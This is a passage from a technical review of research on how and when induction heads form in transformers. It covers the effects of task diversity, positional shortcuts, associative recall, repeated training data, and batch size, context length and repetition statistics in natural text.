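Bietti and colleagues report the first three effects as slower learning and do not distinguish a later start from a more gradual rise. The fourth concerns how well copying carries over to new outputs. Learning was faster with fixed triggers, but the head then responded only to the triggers used in training. When the triggers varied, it responded to any repeated character, as the definition of an induction head requires.

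Another experiment suggests that the head takes time to form even when the model doesn't have to learn the ordinary pairs. The researchers trained a simplified model only on the trigger outputs and removed the layer that would store ordinary pairs. They also froze different parts of the model for the first 300 steps. The attention weights learned nothing until the output weights had learned to copy. The output weights could learn first because the right character was always somewhere in the context, so even unfocused attention picked up some of it. The second layer's matching then developed more easily than the first layer's attention to the previous position. The circuit formed from the output backwards, although training both layers together worked better than training them separately.

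### The number of tables decides whether a head forms

Edelman and colleagues used an unlimited supply of tables, and Bietti and colleagues used one table with exceptions. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied the range in between. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 tables, usually with ten symbols each.

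With a limited set, a model can memorise the tables and use the context only to recognise which one produced the sequence. Recognising a known table takes fewer symbols than estimating a new one, so this strategy does better on the training data but fails on unfamiliar tables. Both recognition and estimation can use single-symbol or pair counts, which gives four methods:

| | Single-symbol counts | Pair counts |
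|---|---|---|
| Recognise a memorised table | Find tables that produce similar symbol frequencies | Find tables that make the observed pairs likely |
| Estimate from the context alone | Predict the most frequent symbols | Predict what followed the current symbol before |

Only the bottom right method uses an induction head. A weighted mixture of the four methods reproduced the models' predictions almost perfectly, and the weights showed which method dominated at each stage.

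After 839 training steps, models trained on more than about 64 tables did nearly as well on new tables as on familiar ones, while models trained on fewer did much worse on new tables. With 128 tables, the induction head appeared at about 600 steps. Performance on new tables then gradually worsened as the model went back to using memorised tables, much as in-context learning faded in the image experiments.

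The threshold depends on how easy the tables are to memorise. A model four times as wide needed about 1,024 tables before the in-context pair solution appeared, probably because it memorised faster. With two symbols, even 2,048 tables were not enough. A two-symbol table has only two independent probabilities, compared with 90 for ten symbols. Edelman and colleagues' models formed induction heads with two symbols, but they received a new table for every sequence.

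Gibson and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten symbols and measured attention patterns as well as predictions. They found two thresholds:

| Tables in the training set | What happens to the induction head |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It does not form |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It forms, but memorised tables eventually replace it |
| More than about 7,000 | It forms and stays |

The upper threshold is extrapolated. Models trained on more tables took longer to stop using the head, and the curve fitted to these times goes to infinity at about 7,000 tables. A separate estimate, based on how many tables the models memorised, gave about 5,000.

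The number of tables affected whether the head formed, but above the lower threshold, adding more didn't change when it formed. Of 64 runs with 94 tables, some formed the head fairly soon and the rest did not form it within 50,000 steps. In Singh and colleagues' image task, by contrast, more classes delayed matching. Adding classes meant more items to tell apart, whereas adding tables kept the same ten symbols.

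The lower threshold depends on which solution forms first. The number of tables needed roughly doubled when the researchers slowed only the learning of previous-symbol attention, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorising by giving the second MLP the identity of the table in use. Nguyen and Reddy had found a similar race between memorising and matching in a one-layer model.

The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity instead. In a reduced version of the memorising circuit, the threshold rose steeply with the size of the vector that identifies the table, and removing one layer from the second MLP cut it by a factor of ten. Memorising can therefore fail because it is too slow at first or because it runs out of capacity later.

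The memorising circuit also uses a previous-token head when it recognises tables by their pairs. Its second layer averages information about pairs across the whole sequence, without matching the current symbol. Here too, a previous-token head can be a misleading sign of an induction head.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general explanation based on a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising has the lower loss on the training tasks, but it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. A preference for simple solutions favours the general one at first, but memorising's lower loss matters more as training goes on. The paper's formula, which has three adjustable numbers, closely predicted the outputs of transformers on problems about urns, regression and classification. It also correctly predicted that the time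 until memorising takes over would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The formula describes models' predictions but doesn't identify the heads that produce them.

### Position as a shortcut

Data can also lack diversity in where repetitions occur. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied sequences in which ℓ filler tokens come before a trigger and its output, and another ℓ come before the trigger appears again. If ℓ is 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the right answer is always at position 5. A model can then learn to copy from position 5 without matching the trigger. This shortcut is always right in training but fails when the two stretches of filler have different lengths.

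Kawata and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on what they call the max-sum ratio:

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\,(q_\ell/\ell)}{\sum_\ell\,(q_\ell/\ell)}$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ. Each length strengthens a different positional association, while all lengths strengthen the same rule for matching a trigger. The ratio compares the strongest positional association with the combined support for matching. For three sets of lengths, with every length in the set equally common, it comes to:

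| Filler lengths | R |
|---|---|
| 3 only | 1.00 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| 8 to 13 | 0.21 |

A low enough ratio produces an induction head that works for all filler lengths that fit in the context, and a high one produces the positional shortcut. The threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the number of possible triggers, because the model stores a separate match for each trigger, while the shortcut works for all of them. With more possible triggers, the spacing therefore has to vary more for an induction head to form.

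This need not conflict with Bietti and colleagues' finding that fewer triggers slowed learning. They varied the number of triggers within a sequence, and each extra trigger gives the model more copying to learn from. Kawata and colleagues used one trigger per sequence and varied how many tokens could fill that role. This is closer to Bietti and colleagues' use of varying triggers, which also made matching harder to learn.

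Longer sequences also lower the ratio, but they take more computation. If the threshold is exactly 1 divided by the number of triggers, then for four triggers the suitable mixture requiring the least computation has filler lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Using only short lengths in equal shares is much less efficient, because the number of different lengths needed grows exponentially with the number of triggers.

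The proof covers a one-layer model that receives the identity of the previous token as part of its input, so the model doesn't need a previous-token head. The proof also allows only one large update to the output weights and one to the attention weights. Kawata and colleagues therefore trained ordinary three-layer transformers on the same task. More varied spacing again improved accuracy when they moved the first trigger, but the change from shortcut to matching was more gradual than in the theory. These experiments tested which solution the models learned, not when an induction head emerged.

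## Recall tasks: context length and repeated examples

In many of the image and Markov chain experiments, the induction head had to compete with something easier to learn. Associative recall removes most of that competition. The model reads a list of pairs, then sees the first member of one pair again and has to give its partner. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, use this example, with letters as tokens:

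Y I &nbsp; A X &nbsp; U R &nbsp; Z Y &nbsp; C A &nbsp; Z ?

The answer is Y, which followed Z earlier in the list. The researchers pair the tokens at random for every new sequence, so memorising pairs doesn't help, and only the final answer counts towards the loss. Recall accuracy, used earlier to test finished models, measures the same skill, but here the models also train on the task. The main remaining obstacle is finding one relevant token among many, which is enough to cause long delays.

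### Nineteen numbers, three of which form the head

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* starts with an ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer. After 300 training steps on lists of eight pairs, the model's weights had a simple structure that matched the standard induction circuit.

To explain this structure, the researchers simplified both the task and the model. They represented items and labels as random vectors of D numbers. Each item also has a random position vector, and its label has the same vector with the two halves swapped. The model can therefore learn which item comes before a label, but not to look at a fixed place in the list. Each layer appends its result to the residual stream instead of adding it, so signals never overlap. The model has 28D² weights, or 28,672 when D is 32, but the researchers prove that training can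 change them in only 19 independent ways, regardless of D.

The proof relies on symmetry. Random vectors have no preferred direction, so rotating all the items and labels together produces equally likely data. The average gradient must therefore stay the same under any such rotation. This rules out almost every change to the weights except multiplying all directions by the same number, though the position vectors also allow the swap of halves. Weights of zero have this form, and each training step preserves it. Three numbers describe the first layer, twelve the second and four the output. The theorem assumes that the weights start at zero and that every step averages over all possible data, but models trained on random batches also ended up with the predicted structure.

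Only three of the 19 numbers grow large:

- a, how strongly each label attends to the item before it
- b, how strongly the query attends to a label that has received the matching item
- c, how strongly the output reproduces what the second layer retrieved

Together these three make up an induction head, which forms without the other 16, as the clamping results suggested. Reddy described the circuit with three equivalent numbers but put them in by hand. Here they result from training all the weights with gradient descent.

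### Twice as many pairs take four times as many steps

The time before the head forms grows with the square of N, the number of pairs, according to the paper's second theorem. The theorem assumes that only a, b and c can change, that they start at zero and that training follows the gradient continuously. All the vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, no position attends to itself, and the query is always about the last pair. The model still needs an induction head, because the random position vectors contain no information about which pair is last.

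Under these assumptions, the last label's attention to its own item is

$$A=\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+2N-2}$$

and the query's attention to that label is

$$\frac{e^{bA}}{e^{bA}+2N-1}$$

Both start evenly split across the whole list. The argument then covers the three numbers in the order they grow.

The model learns the output first. Untrained attention averages everything in the list, and this average contains a small amount of the right label. Reproducing it is slightly better than giving no answer, so c grows at a rate of about 1/N.

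Once the model has learned c, better matching helps, but the signal is weak. The first layer mixes the right item into the right label at a strength of only about 1/(2N), and that label makes up only about 1/(2N) of what the second layer retrieves. These two factors multiply, so b grows at a rate proportional to 1/N². Attention to the previous token develops last, because raising a has no effect until b is above zero.

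| Number | Rate of growth | Time to reach 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| c (output) | 1/N at first | 0.7N |
| b (matching) | 1/(2N²) once c is near 1 | about 1.0N² |
| a (previous token) | b times the rate for b | about 1.7N² |

The theorem gives the order and the powers of N. The constants in the table come from solving the paper's equations for large N.

The paper counts a number as having emerged when it reaches 1/2, which is very early in the formation of the head. With 16 pairs, raising a to 1/2 increases the last label's attention to its item only from 3% to 5%. From there, a and b speed up each other's growth, and by the same equations both rise sharply at about 2.5N², so the square law should also hold for a finished head. In simulations with only the three numbers, the measured times approached the predicted quadratic curve, although the researchers lowered the threshold for a and b to 0.1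 to make the gap between them easier to see.

This delay is a shift, and it is larger in tokens than in steps. Doubling the number of pairs also doubles the length of each sequence, so at a fixed batch size the head needs four times as many steps and about eight times as many tokens. (In natural text, where a longer context also contains more repetition, Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts made the heads form in fewer steps.)

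The dependence on length was milder for Markov chains, where Gibson and colleagues' formula grows more slowly than N. One likely reason is that a longer Markov chain contains more earlier occurrences of the current symbol and more predictions to learn from, while a longer recall list still has only one relevant pair and one question.

### The same delay in larger transformers

Zucchet and colleagues approached the problem through sparse attention, meaning attention concentrated on a few tokens. They argued that attention starts out roughly even, so a single relevant token among T tokens has a weight of about 1/T in the model's output. Learning starts slowly because the relevant token has so little effect on the output.

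They first worked this out for a toy model with one attention step. The input is T random vectors with d components each, and the answer is a fixed linear function of the last one. The model has to learn both the function and where to look. As in the recall analysis, the output has to improve before the attention can. Apart from a slowly growing logarithm, the length of the plateau is proportional to

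$$T\sqrt{d}$$

Simulations of the toy model matched this almost exactly. The researchers then trained a two-layer transformer on a harder version of the task, in which the relevant vector could be anywhere and carried a marker, and a four-layer transformer on associative recall. In recall, the number of pairs takes the place of T and the vocabulary size takes the place of d. For recall, they measured the plateau as the number of steps before accuracy reached 5%, and fitted

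$$\text{plateau} = 0.55 \times \text{vocabulary}^{0.79} \times \text{pairs}^{2.25}$$

The effects of doubling each quantity are easier to compare than the exponents:

| Model and task | Twice the length or pairs | Twice the dimension or vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, linear function | 2.0 times as long | 1.4 times as long |
| Two-layer transformer, linear function | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
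| Four-layer transformer, recall | 4.8 times | 1.7 times |

By the fitted formula, a model with a vocabulary of 256 tokens needs about 22,500 steps with 16 pairs and 107,000 with 32.

The exponent of 2.25 is close to the 2 in the theorem about three numbers. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that recall depends so strongly on length because the model has to learn two sparse attention patterns together, each of which adds to the exponent. The same idea explains the theorem's exponent, since each layer contributes a factor of 1/N. But the two exponents are close partly by luck, because the theorem assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the transformers were trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each weight's updates. With Adam, the task with one attention pattern had an exponent of 0.80, and two of those would add up to only 1.6.

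Two features of the measurement could have made the exponent too high. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each setting, and harder settings needed smaller rates, so training may have taken more steps partly because each step was smaller. With fewer than 20 pairs, a model can also pass the 5% threshold by only guessing among the values in the list. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that shallow transformers often develop a partial solution of this general kind while their loss is flat. For short lists, the fit may therefore be based on when the partial solution formed instead of when the induction head did.

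The recall models had a single sudden improvement, and attention in the two layers of the circuit sharpened at the same time. This is consistent with the theorem's fixed order, in which b always comes before a, because that order concerns numbers that are still too small to have much effect on attention. By the time either pattern is visible on a graph, both are growing fast.

In the linear task, the plateau was shorter and depended less on length when the relevant vector was always in the same position than when the model had to find it by its marker. Doubling the length made the plateau 1.2 times as long when the position was fixed, and 1.5 times as long when the model had to use the marker. An induction head can't rely on a fixed position, because the earlier occurrence of a token can be anywhere.

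The vocabulary result fits Singh and colleagues' suggestion that a larger vocabulary delays induction heads. As in ordinary text, though, the delay here could come from matching as well as copying.

### Repeating a pair and repeating a token

If the head forms late because the relevant token is hard to find, showing that token more often should help it form sooner. Zucchet and colleagues tested two ways of doing this, which the slides for their talk on *The emergence of sparse attention* illustrate with the Harry Potter books. The name "Harry Potter" recurs many times within a chapter, which is in-context repetition. It is also more common across the books than "Sirius Black", which is cross-sample repetition.

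For in-context repetition, the query's pair appeared B times in the list on average, with B set to 1, 2, 4 or 8. A list with B = 3 might be:

Z Y &nbsp; A X &nbsp; Z Y &nbsp; C A &nbsp; Z Y &nbsp; Z ?

Before training, attention spread evenly over the five pairs gives Y 30% of the weight, compared with 10% if Y appeared once. In the toy model, this repetition shortens the plateau by a factor of B, the same effect as making the sequence B times shorter.

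For cross-sample repetition, the researchers picked two tokens and used one of them as the query more often than chance, with probability p. The toy model's plateau then becomes proportional to

$$\frac{T\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{p^2 d+(1-p)^2}}$$

With d = 256, setting p to 0.2 makes the plateau 3.3 times shorter. The model first learns what to do with the common vector, and this pushes its attention toward the right place. Better attention then speeds up learning for all the other vectors, so the plateau is shorter even in tests without repetition.

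Both kinds of repetition also helped on associative recall. The models learned up to about four times as fast with in-context repetition and twice as fast with cross-sample repetition, as measured on lists without repetition. The repetition mainly changed when the models learned the task. The results also fit Chan and colleagues' finding that bursty sequences favour in-context learning.

Repeating the pair sped up learning less than shortening the list would have. If repeating the pair twice were as good as halving the list, the fitted formula would predict a speed-up of 4.8 from B = 2 alone. Part of the difference may come from a shortcut. In the list above, Y is the most common value, so a model can answer correctly by picking it without matching Z. When every pair appears once, this shortcut is no better than guessing. More repetition always sped up learning on the training data, but too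 much of it produced models that failed on lists without repetition. Some of these models began to improve late in training. Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to the few training lists in which the pair wasn't repeated, which a model can only solve by matching.

### Repeating documents damages copying

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic found that repeating training data could harm induction heads. They trained language models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. Most of the text appeared only once, and the rest was a small random sample repeated many times.

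An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage. Far fewer repeats did less, as did far more repeats of a smaller sample. In one case, 90% of the training tokens were unique and the other 10% came from showing 0.1% of the data 100 times. A model with 800 million parameters then predicted new text about as well as a normal model with 340 million.

Copying suffered more than general prediction. As a test, Hernandez and colleagues measured the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. They expressed each result as the size of a normally trained model with the same score. With 3% of the training tokens coming from repeats, and the most harmful number of repeats, the results were:

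| Measure | Loss in effective model size |
|---|---|
| Predicting new text | At most 1.15 times smaller |
| Prefix-matching score | About 1.5 times smaller on average |
| Copying the paragraph | Up to 3 times smaller |

Copying suffered disproportionately at every level of repetition tested, but prefix matching did only when repeats made up a fairly small share of the training data. Elsewhere, the paper reports a 2x loss in prefix matching.

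The effect was extreme in a two-layer model trained on 50% repeated data. Extra copies of the paragraph normally make the next one easier to predict, but they made no difference for this model. Hernandez and colleagues thought that a simpler copying head, which ignores what came before the token it attends to, had entirely replaced the induction head. A normal model gave a 68% probability to "ley" in "unDursleyish", where it could use earlier mentions of the Dursleys, but another two-layer model, trained with a smaller share of repeats, gave it 0.4%.

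However, the damage to copying can't all come from induction heads, because repeated data also made one-layer models, which have none, worse at copying names. Hernandez and colleagues also used logit attribution to check whether the induction head in a two-layer model had weakened or other heads were interfering with it, and found weak signs of both.

Their explanation for the damage is a rough calculation. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, a model half that size has about 2.2, and perfectly memorised text has a loss of zero. If 10% of the training tokens are repeats, memorising them at the cost of half the model's effective size gives an average loss of

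$$0.9\times 2.2+0.1\times 0=1.98$$

This is slightly better than 2.0, so training favours memorising even though it makes the model much worse on new text. The calculation also explains why the middle of the range is worst. The model can't memorise a large sample it sees only twice, and memorising a tiny sample shown thousands of times uses little of its capacity. In between, the model can memorise the sample, but doing so uses much of its capacity.

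### Why repetition can help and harm

An induction head can use a repetition only if both occurrences are in the same context. When a pair recurs within a list, the model can attend to the first occurrence. When a document recurs after a billion tokens of other text, the earlier copy is no longer in the input, so it can help only if the model has stored it in its weights.

Repetition across training doesn't always favour memorising. Zucchet and colleagues' cross-sample repetition sped up the formation of the induction head because the common tokens had a new partner in every list. The same question recurred many times, but its answer kept changing and was always in the context. In a repeated document, the continuation is the same each time, so it can be memorised.

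| What recurs | What follows it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A pair within one list | The same partner | Looking back, or picking the most common value |
| A query token in many lists | A new partner in each list | Looking back |
| A document throughout training | The same text | Memorising |

The image experiments fit this distinction. A character with a fixed label is like a small repeated document, and models trained on fewer characters, each seen more often, relied more on memory.

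Zucchet and colleagues timed when the ability first appeared, while Hernandez and colleagues measured its strength after 100 billion tokens, long after induction heads normally form. Hernandez and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether the heads formed late, formed weakly, or formed normally and then deteriorated. Deterioration is plausible because, if the repeats were spread evenly, a sample shown 100 times would have come up only about five times in the first 5 billion tokens, by which point the heads in Olsson and colleagues' models had formed. Most of the pressure to memorise would have come later. In some runs with 90% repeated data, the loss on new text fell, rose in the middle of training and then fell again, so those models did lose something they had already learned. But Hernandez and colleagues didn't track prefix matching during training, so we can't tell whether the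 induction heads deteriorated at that point.

Even in Zucchet and colleagues' toy model, where cross-sample repetition shortens the plateau, it slows learning in the long run because the model sees too little of everything else. They suggest that varying data diversity during training could help, and note that infants also experience more varied input as they grow. Their experiments kept the amount of repetition constant within each run, so they don't show whether a model would keep the early advantage if the repetition stopped once the head had formed.

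## Natural text: predicting formation from batch size, context size and repeated word pairs

Nobody controls how often a pair of words recurs in natural text or how far apart the repeats are, yet language models trained on it reliably form induction heads. Aoyama and Wilcox found that the heads formed after about 64 million tokens in small GPT-2 models that they trained themselves and after about 2 billion in the public Pythia models. They also noticed that changing the batch size changed when the heads formed. In a follow-up presented at ICML in 2026, Aoyama and colleagues tried to use the training settings alone to predict when the heads form, and then to find out what the text itself contributes.

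### A formula for the emergence point

Most of the runs used a two-layer, GPT-2-style model with 50 million parameters, trained for one pass on 1 billion tokens of English web text from the CC100 corpus. The researchers varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences with the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, and the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens with the batch size fixed at 16. They also trained models with 125 million and 350 million parameters, in seven settings each, and used public checkpoints of six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. No induction heads formed at the three shortest contexts, and excluding those runs left 35 models.

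A regression on the logarithms of the emergence points gave the number of steps U before the heads start to form:

$$U=\frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},\qquad T=e^{13.26}\approx 574{,}000$$

With a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the two terms in the denominator are about 2.79 and 73.5, so the formula predicts about 2,800 steps. The measured average over three runs was about 3,200. For Pythia's batch of 1,024 and context of 2,048, the formula predicts about 390 steps.

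Multiplying both sides by B × C converts steps to tokens:

$$N=T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Both exponents are now positive, so any increase in batch or context that brings the heads forward in steps puts them back in tokens:

| Change | Steps before the heads form | Tokens before the heads form |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the batch size | 1.3 times fewer | 1.5 times more |
| Twice the context size | 1.5 times fewer | 1.3 times more |

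Batch size and context size both shift when induction heads form. A longer context also made the rise in head strength steeper, while a larger batch had no clear effect on the slope. Models trained with larger batches ended up with weaker heads, which is not surprising because every run stops at 1 billion tokens. With 512 sequences per batch, a run lasts only about 1,900 steps, and the heads don't start to form until about step 800.

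### How good are the predictions?

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both counts contain the factor B × C, which the experimenter knows in advance and which varies several thousandfold across the models. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the number of steps for the other 7, repeating this until every model had been held out once. The share of variance explained ranged from 0.77 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.85.

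They also trained six of the settings with three random seeds each:

| Batch | Context | Predicted steps | Observed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The standard deviation across seeds was 2% to 16%, so chance doesn't explain a miss like the one in the fourth row, where the formula is off by a factor of 1.6. In the formula, every doubling of batch or context size helps equally, but in these runs the benefit shrank as the sizes grew. At a batch size of 16, each doubling of the context from 64 to 256 cut the number of steps by a factor of about 1.7, but the last doubling, from 1,024 to 2,048, cut it by a factor of only 1.1. Each doubling of the batch size cut the number of steps by a factor of about 1.5 up to 128 and 1.1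 after that.

A formula that ignores this should predict formation too early for models with large batches and long contexts, and public models have both. For Pythia, it predicts formation at 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found that the best prefix-matching score in Pythia was still only 0.019 at 1.07 billion tokens, then reached 0.93 by the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. This error is modest, but the one for OLMo is much larger. With OLMo's batches of about 4 million tokens, the formula predicts formation at a little over 1 billion tokens. Howe found that an OLMo model had a previous-token head at 8 billion tokens but still copied too weakly to pass the test, which it passed at 12 billion. Copying can lag behind the start of the rise in attention, but it is unlikely to lag by a factor of six or more.

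The formula does better on the 127-million-parameter model that Fittschen and colleagues trained from scratch. With 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, it predicts that induction heads form after 38 million tokens, or about 27 million words of their text. The heads actually formed between 15 and 30 million words. The model's architecture differed from those of the models used in the fit, and its vocabulary was smaller than any of theirs.

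Model size made no measurable difference. When Aoyama and colleagues added it to the regression, its exponent was −0.003 (p = 0.97). Yin and Steinhardt's *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise reports that induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 in seven Pythia models. However, Pythia's public checkpoints are almost a factor of two apart at that stage, so smaller differences in timing would not show up. The models that Aoyama and colleagues trained had more frequent checkpoints, but the largest had only seven times as many parameters as the smallest.

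### Differences between runs with the same settings

The formula gives one training step per setting, so it can't predict which of two runs with the same settings will form induction heads first. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language containing repeated passages. The model's copying passed a fixed threshold at step 5,650 in the earliest run and step 7,400 in the latest. The step at which a previous-token head appeared predicted this order almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.977), typically 975 steps in advance. Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps in advance.

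The reliability of this warning sign depends on the data. In ten runs on the same language without any repetition, neither induction heads nor previous-token heads formed. Howe then designed a second language in which the previous token was useful for ordinary prediction. In that language, previous-token heads appeared in all ten runs in which induction heads could not form, so the warning was false every time. When Howe also required the first signs of copying, there were no false warnings.

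### More repeated pairs make the rise steeper

A longer context puts more tokens into each step, but it also contains more repetition. To separate these effects, Aoyama and colleagues fixed the batch and context sizes, cut CC100 into chunks, and varied the share of training chunks in which at least one pair of neighbouring tokens occurred twice. They selected whole chunks because inserting or deleting pairs would have broken the grammar. Chunks of 64 tokens were a good compromise, since a natural stretch of 1,024 tokens almost always repeats some pair.

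When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. Above that level, the effects were:

| Measure | Effect of more chunks with repeated pairs | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence point | No significant shift | −0.64 | 0.12 |
| Slope of the rise | Steeper | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| Final strength | Higher | not given | not given |

Repetition changed the slope and final strength of induction head formation, but Aoyama and colleagues concluded that it did not shift when the heads formed. On their account, a longer context shifts formation because each step contains more tokens, and it steepens the slope because there is more repetition. If formation had been defined by a fixed threshold, it would have appeared to happen earlier in the same runs.

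The evidence against a shift is weaker than the evidence for a slope change. The p-values imply that the researchers compared only seven runs, in which case a rank correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.75 to be significant. The observed correlation of −0.64 falls short of that, but its sign suggests that the heads form earlier with more repetition. Formation times are also measured coarsely. With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 64, the heads start to form at around 21 million tokens, when the researchers were saving the model only every 10 million tokens, so a shift of 10 or 20% could easily go unnoticed.

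Two other observations suggest that any shift is small. Howe reduced the density of repetition in the artificial language from 0.75 to 0.6 and widened the model, and a forecasting rule calibrated on the original runs still correctly predicted when the heads would form in all ten new runs. In Pythia, models trained on deduplicated text formed their heads between the same two checkpoints as the other models. The first comparison also changed the model's width, and the second can't detect small shifts, but neither shows the large shifts that changing batch size and context size produces.

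Selecting chunks by their repeated pairs may also change the topic, style or vocabulary of the text, and some of the effect could come from those differences. Ruling this out requires a control that matches documents for their repeated pairs.

A formula with no term for particular documents also fits a finding in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. The paper masked 95% of the training samples in a 100-step stretch in the middle of the rise, and the heads continued to develop. It concluded that the heads form through steady accumulation.

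### Frequency and reliability

Whether a chunk contains at least one repeated pair is a crude measure. It treats a chunk with one repetition like a chunk with twenty, and it ignores all the times a token came back and something else followed. Aoyama and colleagues therefore replaced it with two numbers, which they illustrate with this sequence:

A B C D E F A B E F

Frequency is the share of tokens that have occurred before in the same context. The last four tokens have, so the frequency is 4/10, or 0.4. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before:

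| Repeated token | Followed earlier by | Followed now by | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | yes |
| B | C | E | no |
| E | F | F | yes |
| F | A | (end of sequence) | no |

Two of the four match, so the reliability is 0.5. Multiplying frequency by reliability gives the share of tokens that start a repeated pair, here 0.2. Frequency determines how often an induction head can make a prediction, and reliability determines how often that prediction is right.

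To set both numbers freely, the researchers generated text from a table of which tokens follow which in CC100, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. This text has the local statistics of English but no sentences or topics. The first half of each 64-token sequence had no repeated tokens. In the second half, probabilities set by the researchers determined whether each position reused an earlier token and whether it completed an earlier pair.

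They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, and recorded the best prefix-matching score at the end of training. Lowering either number far enough prevented the heads from forming, but reliability mattered more. Copying is still useful when there are half as many chances to do it, but it is hardly worth learning when it is wrong nine times out of ten. At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed whenever the reliability was 0.3 or higher. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even when 90% of the tokens were repeats. So a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3 produced heads, while a frequency of 0.3 with a reliability of 0.1 did not, although both settings contain the same number of repeated pairs.

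Aoyama and colleagues summarised the grid with a smooth curve, in which P_A is frequency and P_B is reliability:

$$\text{score}=\sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472\ln P_A+1.251\ln P_B+2.322)\big)$$

The function σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. The coefficient for reliability is 2.65 times the one for frequency. The predicted score is exactly 0.5 where the expression in the inner brackets is zero, which gives the boundary

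$$P_B=0.156\times P_A^{-0.378}$$

At a frequency of 0.1, the boundary is at a reliability of 0.37, and at a frequency of 0.01, it is at 0.89. If repeated tokens become ten times rarer, they have to be about 2.4 times as reliable to compensate. The boundary is where the score reaches 0.5, so the models with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 could still form weak heads slightly below it.

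All of this concerns final strength, not when the heads form. Training stopped after a fixed amount of text, so a model listed as having no heads might only have been slow to form them. Less repetition makes the rise more gradual, so some models near the boundary could have crossed it with more training.

The boundary was in about the same place when the researchers used logit attribution, but the strongest heads were elsewhere on the grid. When frequency and reliability were both 0.9, prefix matching was very high but logit attribution was only moderate, lower than in some models with less repetition. Recall accuracy rose more gradually across the grid, and some models with strong heads still had low accuracy.

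### Ordinary web text falls below the boundary

Aoyama and colleagues also measured frequency and reliability in four collections of real text. The table shows their averages for 64-token sequences, with GPT-2's division into tokens, next to the reliability that the boundary formula would require at each frequency:

| Text collection | Frequency | Reliability | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
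| CC100 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| FineWeb | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Dolma | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The Pile | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.23 |

The researchers trained three seeds on CC100 with a context size of 64, and induction heads formed in all three, although by this standard none should have. They roughly estimate the threshold in natural text as a frequency between 0.1 and 0.2 and a reliability between 0.1 and 0.15. This is lower than the fitted boundary, but the reliability range is still above CC100's average.

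A likely reason is that reliability varies widely between tokens, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a passage has ten repeated tokens. Nine are words like "the" and "of", each followed by something new, and the tenth is the first half of an unusual surname, which is always followed by the second half. The average reliability is only 0.1, but a head that copied only after the first half of the surname would be right every time it copied. In the generated text, all repeated tokens had the same chance of completing an earlier pair, so there were no unusually reliable tokens to learn from. The researchers mention this uniformity and leave open whether it is a reasonable imitation of language. Until someone varies it, the boundary is better treated as evidence about the relative importance of frequency and reliability than as a test to apply to a corpus.

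The tokenizer also creates some of the repetition that models learn from. A tokenizer with a small vocabulary splits more words into pieces, and the pieces of a repeated word form repeated pairs. In CC100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the average reliability was 0.17 with the tokenizer of Google's T5, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and 0.12 with that of Meta's LLaMA 3, which has about 128,000.

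### Word order, word categories and word frequencies

In a last set of experiments, Aoyama and colleagues replaced the English statistics with artificial transition tables, to see which features of language matter besides repetition. They varied three properties:

- Local dependency, meaning that the current token affects which token comes next.
- Categories, meaning groups of tokens with similar successors, somewhat like nouns or verbs.
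- The overall distribution of tokens, which was uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian.

Tokens that don't affect what comes next all have the same successors, so they can't form distinct categories. That left nine tables. The researchers combined each table with several levels of repetition and measured prefix matching:

| Frequency and reliability | Tables that produced induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | None |
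| 0.1 and 0.3 | Only the Zipfian table with local dependency and categories |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | All six tables with local dependency |

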